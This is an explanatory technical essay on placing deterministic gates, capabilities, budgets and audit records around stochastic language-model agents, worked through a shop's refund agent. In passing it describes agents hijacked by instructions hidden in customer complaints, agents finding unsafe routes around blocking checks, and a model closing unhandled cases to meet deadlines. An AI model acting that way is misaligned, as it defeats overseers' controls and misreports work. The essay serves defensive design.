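# Deterministic control of stochastic AI systems: which limits on authority, spending and audit hold whatever the model outputs

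## How model randomness reaches a controller

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The program reads part of the model's text as a request, such as to look up an order or send a payment, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model for the next round. Language models produce different text on different runs, even from the same input, so agents' behavior also varies between runs. The behavior of the ordinary software around the model doesn't have to vary. The controller is the part of that software that decides which of the model's requests take effect, keeps the budgets and writes the record. It contains the gate, the code that allows or refuses one action at a time. A proposal is a model output that the program reads as a request for an action, and it has no effect until the gate allows it.

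The gate's decision rule can be deterministic, meaning that the same request, recorded state and policy version always produce the same decision. The sequence of decisions will still vary because the sequence of proposals does. If the same Monday were run twice, with the same customers writing the same complaints, the agent may pay out on different orders. A fixed rule can't prevent this variation, but it can keep both runs within the same limits.

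### The refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has tools to look up an order, issue a refund and pass a case to a member of staff. The shop allows at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds a day. The model's provider charges for each token (a word or word fragment) the model reads or writes, so the shop also caps its spending on the model at $10 a day. It wants a record of every decision, including refusals. To apply these rules, the controller has to keep track of how many refunds it has allowed today, how much the model calls have cost today, and which version of the policy is in force.

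The controller makes three kinds of decision. An authority decision determines whether the agent may take a particular action, such as paying $38 on a particular order now. A budget decision determines whether enough money remains under a cap to start the next step. An audit decision determines what goes into the record and which recorded cases a person will review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. Under this scheme, the refund agent could have the right to read a customer's whole order history but not to pay anything.

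The limits differ in what the controller must know to apply them. The controller can apply the $50 limit using only the proposal, but the limit of 20 requires a count that is correct when the controller decides. The $10 cap is harder to apply because the length of a model's answer is unknown until the model has written it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for agents with limited resources, describes token consumption as "stochastic and observable only after the fact".

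### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a refund request as a toy example. Its model has only four possible next tokens, whereas a real one would have tens of thousands and would split the names used here into pieces. The four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give the following probabilities.

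| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder, the code that picks the token, then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of that interval contains the number. With this model at a temperature of 1, the decoder picks a token other than the most likely one in 36% of draws. The chosen token joins the text that the model reads at the next step, so one different draw can change everything after it. This may change a phrase in ordinary chat or a tool call in an agent.

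The draws are pseudo-random, so the model produces the same tokens again if an operator fixes the random number generator's seed, the model's weights, the input and the numerical environment. The other obvious remedy is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so implementations usually treat this setting as a special case and take the highest-scoring token without a draw.

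Hosted models vary even then because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. A provider's server groups requests from many customers into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model outputs. Thinking Machines Lab argued in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the main cause of the variation is batch size, which changes with the load on the server. It noted that an older explanation, parallel computations finishing in an unpredictable order, accounts for little of the variation because this rarely affects a typical pass through a language model.

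Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's choice of next token. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on one sequence at a time for 32,640 next-token choices, repeated that run as a check, and then ran the same sequences in batches of 32. The two solo runs agreed on every token. The batched run changed 62 tokens, or 0.19%, and in all 62 cases the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. In a separate comparison of number formats, the count was zero with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16 and 320 with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format.

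If the steps were independent, a rate of 0.19% would give a 300-token reply about a 43% chance of at least one change. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out answers to school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed between the solo and the batched run, though a difference could be only a change of wording. This was before any attempt to train the effect away. They also found that the effect vanished at certain input lengths. With inputs of 512 tokens, their model was stable at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens its output varied for batches of 8 and 16. A team that tests its endpoint at only one length and sees identical answers may therefore be wrong to conclude that the model is deterministic.

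Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests in which every request was sent alone, one after another, and answers still differed when the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt with the same opening. Some current models don't let users adjust the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the parameters that Anthropic's model ignores, and users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message that permits only the default value of 1. Inference can be made reproducible, though most methods slow it down somewhat. A controller that requires repeatable outputs therefore depends on conditions that the shop running it usually doesn't control.

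### One turn of the loop

A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The controller first checks whether enough of today's $10 budget is left for another model call. If so, the program assembles the model's input from the message, the shop's refund policy and the order history. On this run, the model outputs a request to refund $38 on order A173. The program parses the text into an action with an order number and an amount. The gate checks the amount against the $50 limit and the day's refund count against the limit of 20, and allows the refund. The controller raises the count, the payment service sends the money, and the decision and its inputs go into the record. The result becomes part of the model's next input, and the model writes to the customer.

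Hydari and Iqbal write this loop as S → Y → A → O → S′, where S is the state, Y is the model's output, A is the action parsed from it, O is the observation that comes back, and S′ is the new state. The gate should sit between A and O, after the program has parsed the proposed action and before anything outside has changed. On another run of the same case, the model might ask the customer for a photograph, or propose $60 to include compensation for the trouble. Sampling determines whether the $60 proposal appears, but the gate refuses it whenever it does.

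Many agents have no such component. In the common ReAct pattern, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, one model chooses the strategy, picks and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that nothing outside the model can reject its output, and that a stuck agent continues until an external budget stops it. In the pilot study of their design, which adds checks at each level, fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections they observed. With only nine corrections, this is at most a hint that simple checks can make many of the corrections an agent needs. Systems with a gate are designed to prevent anything from bypassing it. In *AllPath* (2026), a deployed trading agent, every order goes through the same coded gate, whether a user requested it in chat, a preset rule triggered it or the agent selected an options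 trade by itself. *Agentao* (2026), a general runtime for agents, also separates the model's proposals from execution, which only the host application can authorise.

Srinivasan (2026), in *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns*, calls this the stochastic-deterministic boundary and defines it as a contract among four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject signal. In the shop, the model is the proposer, the gate is the verifier, and the commit step is the payment together with the new count. The reject signal, which is easy to forget, is the message the model receives after the gate refuses a refund. Without it, the model's next input contains no sign that the refund failed, and the model may well tell the customer that the money is on its way.

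That contract describes a single step from proposal to action, but doesn't specify how much an agent may do before that step. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a "Deterministic Envelope" to address this. The envelope starts from a state that the process has already accepted, contains any number of model and tool calls, and ends in an exit check whose conditions the designers fixed before the run. The agent may take any route inside the envelope, but its results are only working material until they pass the check. The agent must also be unable to change the conditions, so the shop cannot give it any tool that can edit the policy file or the counter.

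The envelope includes a test for which differences between outputs matter. Let π(y) stand for the properties of an output y that later steps in the process use. Two outputs y and y′ are equivalent for the process if π(y) = π(y′). For the refund agent, π would keep the type of action, the order number and the amount, and drop the wording. Two runs that produce different apologies but the same $38 refund request for order A173 are then equivalent. A run that produces a $35 request isn't equivalent to them, although it also passes the gate. An exit check can admit several different results, and Mandl and colleagues state that it doesn't make repeated runs agree.

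Their example is a coding agent that has to add validation of IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment system. Two runs structure the code differently, but both pass and are equivalent. A third uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so the exit check rejects it even though the code may work. If the requirement never mentioned lowercase letters, one version might accept a lowercase IBAN and another refuse it, and both would still pass every condition. The test is therefore only as good as the choice of π, and Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it and no experiments yet. Their advice that the exit check must come before any irreversible effect is easier to apply. The refund agent can read, draft and reconsider as much as its budget allows, with the check placed immediately before the payment.

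### The decision as a function

The gate's decision can be written as

d = g(request, state, policy version)

where d is "allow" or "refuse" with a reason, the request is the parsed proposal, the state is what the controller has recorded so far, and the policy version identifies the exact text of the rules. The decision is deterministic if the same three inputs always give the same d. This is a claim about g alone and requires nothing of the model. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) treats a different decision in the same way, namely whether an agent has really finished its task. Its checker is deterministic for a fixed set of three inputs, written out in full, and its guarantee depends on the task contract and on the software that supplies the evidence.

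In practice g tends to pick up extra inputs that nobody wrote down, and the failures are quiet.

- The code reads the system clock to find out which day it is. A request that arrives just before midnight may then get a different answer on a rerun. The time should come in with the request, as a recorded value. *The Determinism Problem*, a newsletter essay on agent infrastructure, adds random identifiers to the same list: code that generates new ones during a rerun has already departed from the original.
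- Two proposals arrive together when the count stands at 19. Both checks read 19, both allow the refund, and the shop has paid 21. Each time g gave the right answer for the state it received, but the state was out of date. The essay's remedy is to let tools run in parallel while every change to the state goes through one agreed order.
- The gate looks up the price of the kettle in a live database, and someone corrects the price an hour later. The controller needs to copy the value into its recorded state and decide from the copy.
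- A manager changes the limit from $50 to $40 in a settings file without a new version number. A $45 refund from that morning now looks like a breach.
- The gate asks a language model whether the complaint sounds genuine. All the variation from sampling and batching is then inside g, and the check itself becomes probabilistic, as Mandl and colleagues note. A perfect log doesn't cure this. Srinivasan uses the term "replay divergence" for the case where a model reads the same recorded events again and produces something different because the prompt or the model version has changed. A model's verdict can still serve as a recorded input to a fixed rule, which keeps the rule deterministic and leaves the verdict as unreliable as it was.

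Race conditions show why it helps to separate the model's behaviour from the record of what happened. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which deals with several agents sharing data, treats a stochastic system as a source of many possible histories. How often a double payment occurs is probabilistic, but a fixed rule can determine whether a particular history contains one.

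None of this makes the rule correct. The shop's policy doesn't check whether an order has already been refunded. If the customer with the cracked kettle writes in twice and the model proposes $38 both times, the gate will allow both payments, on every rerun, as long as they fit within the daily limit on the count. It would enforce a limit mistyped as $500 just as consistently. A consistent mistake is easier to expose than a random one because a single test case is enough, provided somebody thinks of it.

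A worst-case guarantee holds for every possible model output, given stated assumptions about the rest of the system. For example, with a limit of 20 refunds a day and $50 per refund, the shop refunds at most $1,000 a day if every payment passes through the gate, the count is always up to date, and the payment service pays each approved amount only once. A statistical guarantee gives a probability under an assumed distribution of runs, for example that at least 95% of refunds go to customers who were owed one, as long as next month's complaints resemble the ones in the test.

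## Which requirements a rule can guarantee for every model output

The shop's bound of $1,000 a day holds whatever the model writes, while its 95% target depends on which complaints arrive and how the model handles them. Asking how a run could break a requirement helps show which kind of guarantee it can have. A $60 refund breaks the $50 limit at the moment of payment, and nothing later can undo the breach. But an unpaid claim never proves a breach of "the shop eventually pays every valid refund", because the shop might still pay it later.

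### Safety and liveness

The $50 limit is a safety property and eventual payment is a liveness property. To define the two terms, call a finite sequence of actions that have taken effect a history, and call a finite or infinite sequence a run. Let P be the set of runs that meet the requirement, and write σ′ ≼ σ if the run σ begins with σ′. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, use these definitions:

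- Safety: for every run σ outside P, there is a finite σ′ ≼ σ such that every τ with σ′ ≼ τ is also outside P.
- Liveness: for every finite history σ, there is a τ in P with σ ≼ τ.

In the $60 example, σ′ is the history up to and including the payment. Every continuation of σ′ contains that $60 refund and is therefore in breach. For eventual payment, by contrast, every history has a continuation in which the shop pays what it owes.

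Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property, such as "pay every valid refund, and never more than $50". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) recalls a theorem that every requirement one can judge run by run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A designer can therefore split such a requirement and treat the parts separately. Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "someone answers every complaint" becomes a safety property once "within 24 hours" is added, because a complaint still unanswered after 24 hours is a definite breach.

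### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that track a program's steps and stop the program if its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, so it can't enforce a policy that compares runs. It has no information about later steps, and the run may end at any step, so it must reject a history that violates the policy even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that a policy meeting these three constraints is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

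One of his examples resembles the refund agent. A rule can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid. The seller can still comply by doing nothing, so the rule doesn't guarantee delivery.

His result has two practical consequences. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, though it may also forbid harmless runs. Several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together, so the shop can code the $50 check and the daily count separately. The count should go up only after both checks have passed, or refused proposals will count toward the daily refund limit.

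The shop's gate refuses a single proposal and lets the run continue instead of stopping the program. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a matching result for such gates. They can enforce exactly those safety policies that permit at least one run and whose allowed histories the gate's rule language can recognise. As in the work of Ligatti and colleagues, enforcement requires the gate to be sound, meaning that what takes effect always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the gate never interferes with a run that would have obeyed the policy anyway. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that refuses everything would count as enforcing the policy.

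Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more properties if it can also suppress and insert actions. It holds an action back while letting the program continue as if the action had happened, then releases it once the whole sequence has become acceptable, much like a database transaction. With this technique a monitor can enforce what they call renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program which does anything at all eventually performs an audit.

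The technique fails for actions that need a response from outside. A monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply unless the email is sent. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A monitor could enforce this by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to allow or block the payment before it is made, and the payment can't be reversed if no confirmation comes.

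What a controller can enforce therefore depends on the action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions by whether the monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. In the shop, the controller can block a refund but has no basis for starting one, because it can't judge the complaint. It can block or start a handover to staff. It can only observe the passing of time.

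### The proof for the gate

The worst-case guarantee for the gate has a short proof. Let L be the set of allowed histories. Assume that L contains the empty history and is closed under prefixes, which means that every beginning of an allowed history is also allowed. Let hₙ be the history after n proposals, with h₀ empty, and let a be the next proposal. The gate applies this rule:

hₙ₊₁ = hₙa if hₙa is in L, and hₙ₊₁ = hₙ otherwise.

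We can prove by induction that hₙ is in L for every n, whatever the proposals are. This holds for n = 0 because L contains the empty history. Suppose it holds for n. If the gate allows a, then hₙ₊₁ = hₙa, which is in L because the gate has just checked that. If the gate refuses a, then hₙ₊₁ = hₙ, which is in L by assumption. Either way, hₙ₊₁ is in L, which completes the induction. An infinite run is acceptable when all its finite beginnings are in L, so the result also covers infinite runs.

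Closure under prefixes makes the gate transparent, though the induction step does not use it. If a sequence of proposals is allowed, each of its prefixes is allowed too, so the gate refuses none of the proposals.

The proof covers every possible sequence of proposals, so it doesn't use probabilities. The proposals can come from a careful model, a faulty one, or one following instructions that an attacker hid in a complaint. They can also depend on earlier refusals, as when a model tries $49 after the gate has rejected $60. Changing the temperature or switching to a new model changes which sequence arrives, but the proof still applies.

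For the shop, L contains the histories in which no refund exceeds $50 and no day has more than 20 refunds. The gate can test membership using today's count, without rereading the whole history. Ray similarly caps transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v only if total + v ≤ cap. The shop could limit each customer's daily refund total the same way.

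The proof doesn't show whether L is what the shop wanted. To prevent a second refund for the cracked kettle, for example, L would have to limit the total refunded per order. Writing such rules correctly is difficult, and language models are unreliable at it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, reports a benchmark in which models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

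Software can help check a set of rules, provided the rule language is simple. Ray considers whether a given rule set can ever refuse anything. No program can answer this for every rule set if the language has two counters that go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can always answer it, though perhaps slowly, if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The shop's two refund limits are of this simpler kind.

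### What the proof assumes

The proof treats hₙ as the complete list of what has happened. This is true only under complete mediation, which means that every action that matters passes through the gate. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the policy has to cover them all. The shop's agent might also be able to issue store credit or a discount code. If these bypass the gate, the $1,000 bound covers only card refunds. An email can also matter if the agent promises a customer $200 and the shop feels obliged to pay.

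The gate also needs correct state, and Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's variables or rules. The gate must also interpret its inputs correctly. A proposal for "45" is within the limit in dollars but not in pounds, so the request that the gate checks must include the currency.

Checking and acting must form a single step. Otherwise the gate may use an out-of-date count and let a 21st refund through. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, require a system to check an action and commit the new state against the same version of the state. The system can process actions one at a time, or recheck an action whenever the version number has changed. In case it crashes between the commit and the payment, the system first stores a durable note of what it intends to do. After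 a restart, it can then repeat the payment under a rule that makes repetition harmless, or take a compensating action. Nasiri and colleagues state these as requirements for an implementation and don't prove that any system meets them.

Finally, a refusal must be safe. In the proof, refusing leaves the history unchanged, and the history was allowed. This works for a refund, since the shop can leave it unpaid for a while. But suppose the shop lets the agent handle exchanges. The agent charges a customer $12 for a more expensive kettle, and the gate then refuses the shipment. The customer has paid and gets nothing. Because L is closed under prefixes, a policy that allows "charge, then ship" also allows "charge" with nothing after it. If the shop can't accept that outcome, it has to combine the charge and the shipment into one action that the gate allows or refuses as a whole.

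### When the controller has to act

A run in which nothing happens satisfies the $50 limit, the daily count and every other rule that only forbids actions. But the gate can't guarantee that the shop eventually pays every valid refund, because it can only allow payments that have been proposed, and the model might never propose one.

This gap can be large in practice. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which the checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study and needs replication, but it shows why the share of actions blocked is a poor measure of whether the work gets done.

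The shop's controller can guarantee that every case is closed or handed to a person within 24 hours, whatever the model outputs, because it can make the handover itself. It can set a timer when a case opens and pass the case to staff after 23 hours if it is still open. A monitor that can only stop the program couldn't enforce this deadline, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider uses a similar deadline as his example of a safety property that such monitors can't enforce. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies the same idea as the shop's timer to industrial controllers. Its monitors suppress a controller's wrong actions and emit the right ones when the controller, possibly under an attacker's control, fails to emit them.

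The deadline guarantee depends on more components than the $50 limit does. If the controller crashes, the limit still holds because no payment can pass the gate, but the deadline guarantee fails unless another machine takes over the timer. The staff's queue must also accept the case, and the guarantee doesn't extend to whether anyone reads the queue. If the model can close a case by calling a tool, it can meet every deadline by closing cases it hasn't dealt with. The controller should therefore mark a case as closed only after an event it can check, such as a completed payment or the customer's confirmation.

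### Requirements about sets of runs

Some requirements can't be judged from a single run. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty, and their examples include average response time. If the mean response time over all runs, rather than within each run, must be under a second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Average error rates have the same form. If the shop wants at most 2% of its refunds over the year to go to the wrong person, no single wrong refund breaks the requirement.

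Equal treatment of similar customers also involves a comparison. If two customers report the same fault in the same product and one receives $38 while the other receives $20, either payment alone would be fine, but together they violate the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider use the term k-safety for requirements that k finite runs are enough to refute, so equal payment for equal cases is a 2-safety requirement. They also show that one can check a k-safety requirement by treating k copies of the system as one larger system and checking an ordinary safety property of it. A tester can use this idea by giving two copies of the agent the same complaint under different names.

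The classic requirement for preventing information leaks is noninterference, which means that removing what one group of users does must not change what another group observes. The shop's daily limit violates it in a small way, because a customer who is told that no more refunds are possible today learns that 20 others have had one. A gate can never break a safety property by ruling out runs, but this example shows that it can break a hyperproperty such as noninterference.

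A stricter rule on single runs can sometimes guarantee a hyperproperty. If the controller hands over every complaint that has gone an hour without a reply, and the handover sends the customer a reply, then every response takes at most an hour, and so does the average. To prevent leaks, Schneider gives the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The shop could let each session read only one customer's records, so that a message to that customer can't contain anyone else's data. Labels that follow data through a program allow more precise rules. But stricter rules also forbid harmless runs, such as one in which the agent looks at a second customer's order to trace a swapped parcel.

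For equal treatment, the shop could set refund amounts in a table by product price and type of fault, and have the gate reject any other amount. Two customers refunded on the same recorded facts would then get the same amount. The model might still propose a refund for only one of them, or record the same crack as "damaged" for one customer and "worn" for another. A stand-in for the error rate is harder to find, because the gate has no way to identify which refunds are errors. The refund limits only cap the cost of those errors, at $1,000 a day.

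### Sure, almost sure and probable success

Suppose the model sometimes writes a refund request that the program can't parse, and the controller then asks it to try again. Getting a request the program can parse is sure if every possible sequence of outputs leads to one. It is almost sure if some sequences never do but their total probability is zero. It has bounded probability if its chance is at least some stated value, such as 99%.

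If a malformed request is possible on every attempt, success isn't sure, because the model could fail forever. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at least p > 0, regardless of earlier attempts. The probability of n failures in a row is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so an unlimited loop succeeds almost surely, however small p is. When attempts are limited, the guaranteed chance of success depends heavily on p. With three attempts, it is 99.9% for p = 0.9 and only 0.3% for p = 0.001. The $10 budget eventually ends every loop, so the shop can't rely on almost-sure success alone.

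A retry loop may not meet the condition "whatever happened before". At a temperature of zero, repeating the same input may well produce the same malformed request each time. The chance of success can also fall as failed attempts accumulate in the model's input. If the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, every attempt could succeed, but the loop still has a probability of one half of never succeeding.

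Refusals can also change what a model does next. Ray ran 389 tasks containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, once without a gate and once with a gate that relied on a small model's verdicts. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Such changes don't affect a worst-case guarantee, but a success rate measured without the gate may not hold once the gate is in place.

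The controller can guarantee success by counting a handover to staff as an acceptable ending. It allows three attempts, each with a time limit, and passes the case to staff if none produces a readable request. Every case then ends in a readable request or a handover, whatever the model outputs. How many cases end in a handover still depends on the model's probabilities.

Constrained decoding limits which outputs a model can produce. At each step, the decoder gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format and chooses among the rest. If the format requires an order number and an amount, the model can't complete a refund request without both. Parsing then succeeds on the first attempt, provided the model finishes before it reaches its length limit. The format should also let the model escalate the case, because otherwise a model that would have asked for help has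 to fill in a refund request.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) extends this approach from the format of a call to the order of calls. Its system, Agent-C, checks a tool call while the model is generating it, for example to confirm that the required authentication call came earlier. Neither technique ensures that the model chooses the right order number or judges the complaint correctly. The gate is also still needed, because the day's count can change after the model finishes writing.

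### Sorting the refund agent's requirements

Fixed rules also differ in what information they need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes policies that depend on the current call alone, on data from earlier in the run, on how long ago something happened, or on the meaning of free text. Its monitors don't cover the last kind. In the shop, checking the $50 limit requires only the current call, checking the total per order requires earlier data, and checking the 24-hour deadline requires a clock. Whether a complaint is genuine depends on what the text means.

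The table applies these distinctions to thirteen requirements, including some that the shop might add. The first six entries, on refunds, costs and records, all depend on complete mediation and protected state, so their last column lists only what else they need.

| Requirement | Kind of guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $50 | Worst-case | The request states the amount and currency that the payment service will use |
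| At most 20 refunds a day | Worst-case | A trusted clock; checking and counting happen in one step |
| Refunds on an order never exceed its price | Worst-case | A correct price and a full list of earlier refunds on the order |
| No refund before an order lookup | Worst-case | The controller records the lookup itself and doesn't take the model's word for it |
| Model costs stay within $10 a day | Worst-case | The controller knows each call's maximum cost and sets it aside beforehand |
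| No decision takes effect before it is in the record | Worst-case | The gate refuses everything while the record is unavailable |
| Every case is closed or handed to a person within 24 hours | Worst-case, because the controller can act | The timer and the staff's queue work; the model can't close cases by itself |
| Every case yields a readable request or a handover after three attempts | Worst-case (sure success) | Each model call has a time limit; the staff's queue works |
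| No customer sees another customer's data | Worst-case, through a stricter rule | Each session can read only one customer's records and keeps nothing from other sessions |
| Equal recorded facts lead to equal refund amounts | Worst-case for refunds paid, through a stricter rule | A fixed table sets the amount; the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the recorded facts |
| The shop eventually pays every valid refund | None from the gate; the shop can measure the share paid | Future cases resemble the measured ones |
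| At least 95% of refunds go to customers who were owed one | Statistical | Future complaints resemble those in the test, and the model stays the same |
| The agent pays only on genuine complaints | Statistical | Someone has measured how often the person or model judging the complaints is wrong |

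## Deciding what the system may do

The refund limits hold for every model output only if every payment passes through the gate and the shop makes exactly the payment the gate checked. A designer builds the part of the gate that handles authority by listing what the agent's program can affect and issuing narrow permissions for the effects it needs. The gate converts each request to a standard form, checks all conditions together, checks them again just before the action, and refuses the request if any check can't finish.

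### Effects and capabilities

The list should cover everything the program can reach, whether or not the model has a tool for it. For the refund agent, the obvious entries are reading orders, paying refunds and adding cases to the staff's queue. The list should also include store credit, emails to customers, and outgoing web requests, which can carry customers' data out of the shop.

For each effect, the designer also has to determine whether a monitor can block it or only observe it, a distinction drawn by Khoury and Hallé. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) builds this distinction into a policy language for Linux. Some points in the kernel run a check before an operation and can deny it, while others only report what has happened. The compiler rejects any policy that tries to deny an event the system can only report. In the shop, the payment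 provider's notice that a refund has gone out is useful for the record, but a rule triggered by that notice would run too late to enforce the $50 limit.

Each effect the agent needs then gets a capability, an unforgeable and limited permission to perform stated operations on a stated resource. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents in which a capability specifies the resource, the rights, any constraints, the issuer and the holder. It can also have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. A capability can allow an operation, deny it or refer it to a person, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. The controller keeps the capabilities outside the model's reach, so model output such as "I am authorised to do this" grants no authority.

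A narrower capability limits the damage one bad session can do. If the session about the cracked kettle has a general permission to pay refunds, and instructions hidden in the complaint hijack the model, the session can use up all of the day's $1,000. If its capability covers only one refund on order A173, of at most $38, to the card that paid for the kettle, the most it can lose is $38. To issue such a narrow capability, the controller has to establish which order the case concerns before the agent starts. It can get the order from the customer's login and selection on the website, but shouldn't rely on the text of the complaint.

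### One request through the gate

The model might write the order as "A173", "a173" or "order #A173". If the refund history uses one spelling and the request another, a check on the order's total refunds will miss the earlier refund and allow a second. The gate should therefore convert the request into the order's internal identifier, a whole number of cents and a currency code, and send exactly that version to the payment service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes the same problem with files. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking the path.

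Converting requests is much easier when the operations are few and narrowly defined. Zhang's example is Git, a program for tracking versions of code. Git accepts so many options, settings and helper programs that a model free to write Git's arguments can choose code for it to run, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations. The shop should likewise give the agent a refund operation that takes an order and an amount, and no general access to the payment service.

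Agent libOS admits a request r from an agent process p under this rule:

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(Cₚ, r) ∧ ceiling(Mₚ, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and", Cₚ is the set of capabilities the process holds, and Mₚ contains the limits of its current task. The table applies the rule to the request to refund $38 on order A173.

| Condition | What the shop's controller checks |
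|---|---|
| live | The process handling this case is still active |
| cap | It holds a capability for refunds on A173, and $38 is within that capability |
| ceiling | The current task permits refunds, as "resolve this complaint" does and "answer delivery questions" doesn't |
| policyOrHuman | The refund meets the shop's limits, and a person has approved it if the rules require that |
| budget | Enough of the process's resource budget remains for the operation |
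| primitive | The request matches the defined refund operation |

A request must meet every condition, so a manager's approval doesn't make up for a missing capability, and money left in the budget doesn't authorise anyone to spend it. Adding a condition can never let more requests through. If one check is too lenient, the others still limit the damage, unless they rely on the same wrong data. An incorrect price in the order database, for example, would affect both the capability and the check on the order's total.

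In the current format of Agent libOS, leaving the list of permitted effects out of a task's limits adds no restriction, while an empty list forbids all effects. In an older format, an empty list meant no restriction. Code that confused the two formats could treat a ban on all effects as no restriction, so the runtime preserves the old meaning when it converts old records.

### Checking again at dispatch

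Facts can change between the gate's decision and the payment, especially when a person has to approve the payment. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve refunds above $30. The model requests $38 at ten o'clock, a colleague refunds the kettle by hand at noon, and the manager approves the request at three. If the controller then pays without checking again, the customer gets the money twice.

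After an approval, Agent libOS runs the request through the original operation again. It rechecks who is asking and for what, the arguments, the task limits, and whether the target has changed. For Git, the caller must supply a token that summarises the repository's state when the caller last read it. The runtime locks the repository and compares the token with the current state immediately before making the change. The version numbers that Nasiri and colleagues use would allow the same check on the shop's orders. The noon refund would raise the order's version number, so the approved request would fail the comparison. Zhang's design requires such a recheck at every dispatch, although Zhang reports a known exception in the tested version.

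A check can pass, fail or not finish. If the order database is down, the gate can't establish the price of the kettle and must treat the check as failed. The code that handles errors and timeouts must therefore return "refuse", which is easy to get wrong because ordinary tests rarely reach that code. An outage then stops all refunds, but the handover to staff keeps the cases moving. Refusing is safe only before the request is sent. If the payment service stops responding after receiving the request, the money may already be on its way, so Agent libOS records the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly resend the request.

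### Sub-agents, tools and skills

An agent can start a sub-agent, a separate process with its own model calls, to do part of its work. The refund agent might use one to examine customers' photographs. In Agent libOS, delegation can preserve or narrow a permission but never widen it, a property known as attenuation. If C is the parent's authority and C′ the child's, then C′ ⊆ C. This holds at every step, so no sub-agent in a chain of delegations can have more authority than the first agent. The sub-agent examining photographs would be able to read the images for order A173 but not pay refunds.

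The subset rule doesn't limit totals by itself. If the refund agent may pay 20 refunds a day and gives three sub-agents the same permission, each has no more authority than its parent, but with separate counters the four could pay 80 refunds a day. To keep the total at 20, they must share one counter. Agent libOS does this for resource budgets by counting each use against the process and all its ancestors.

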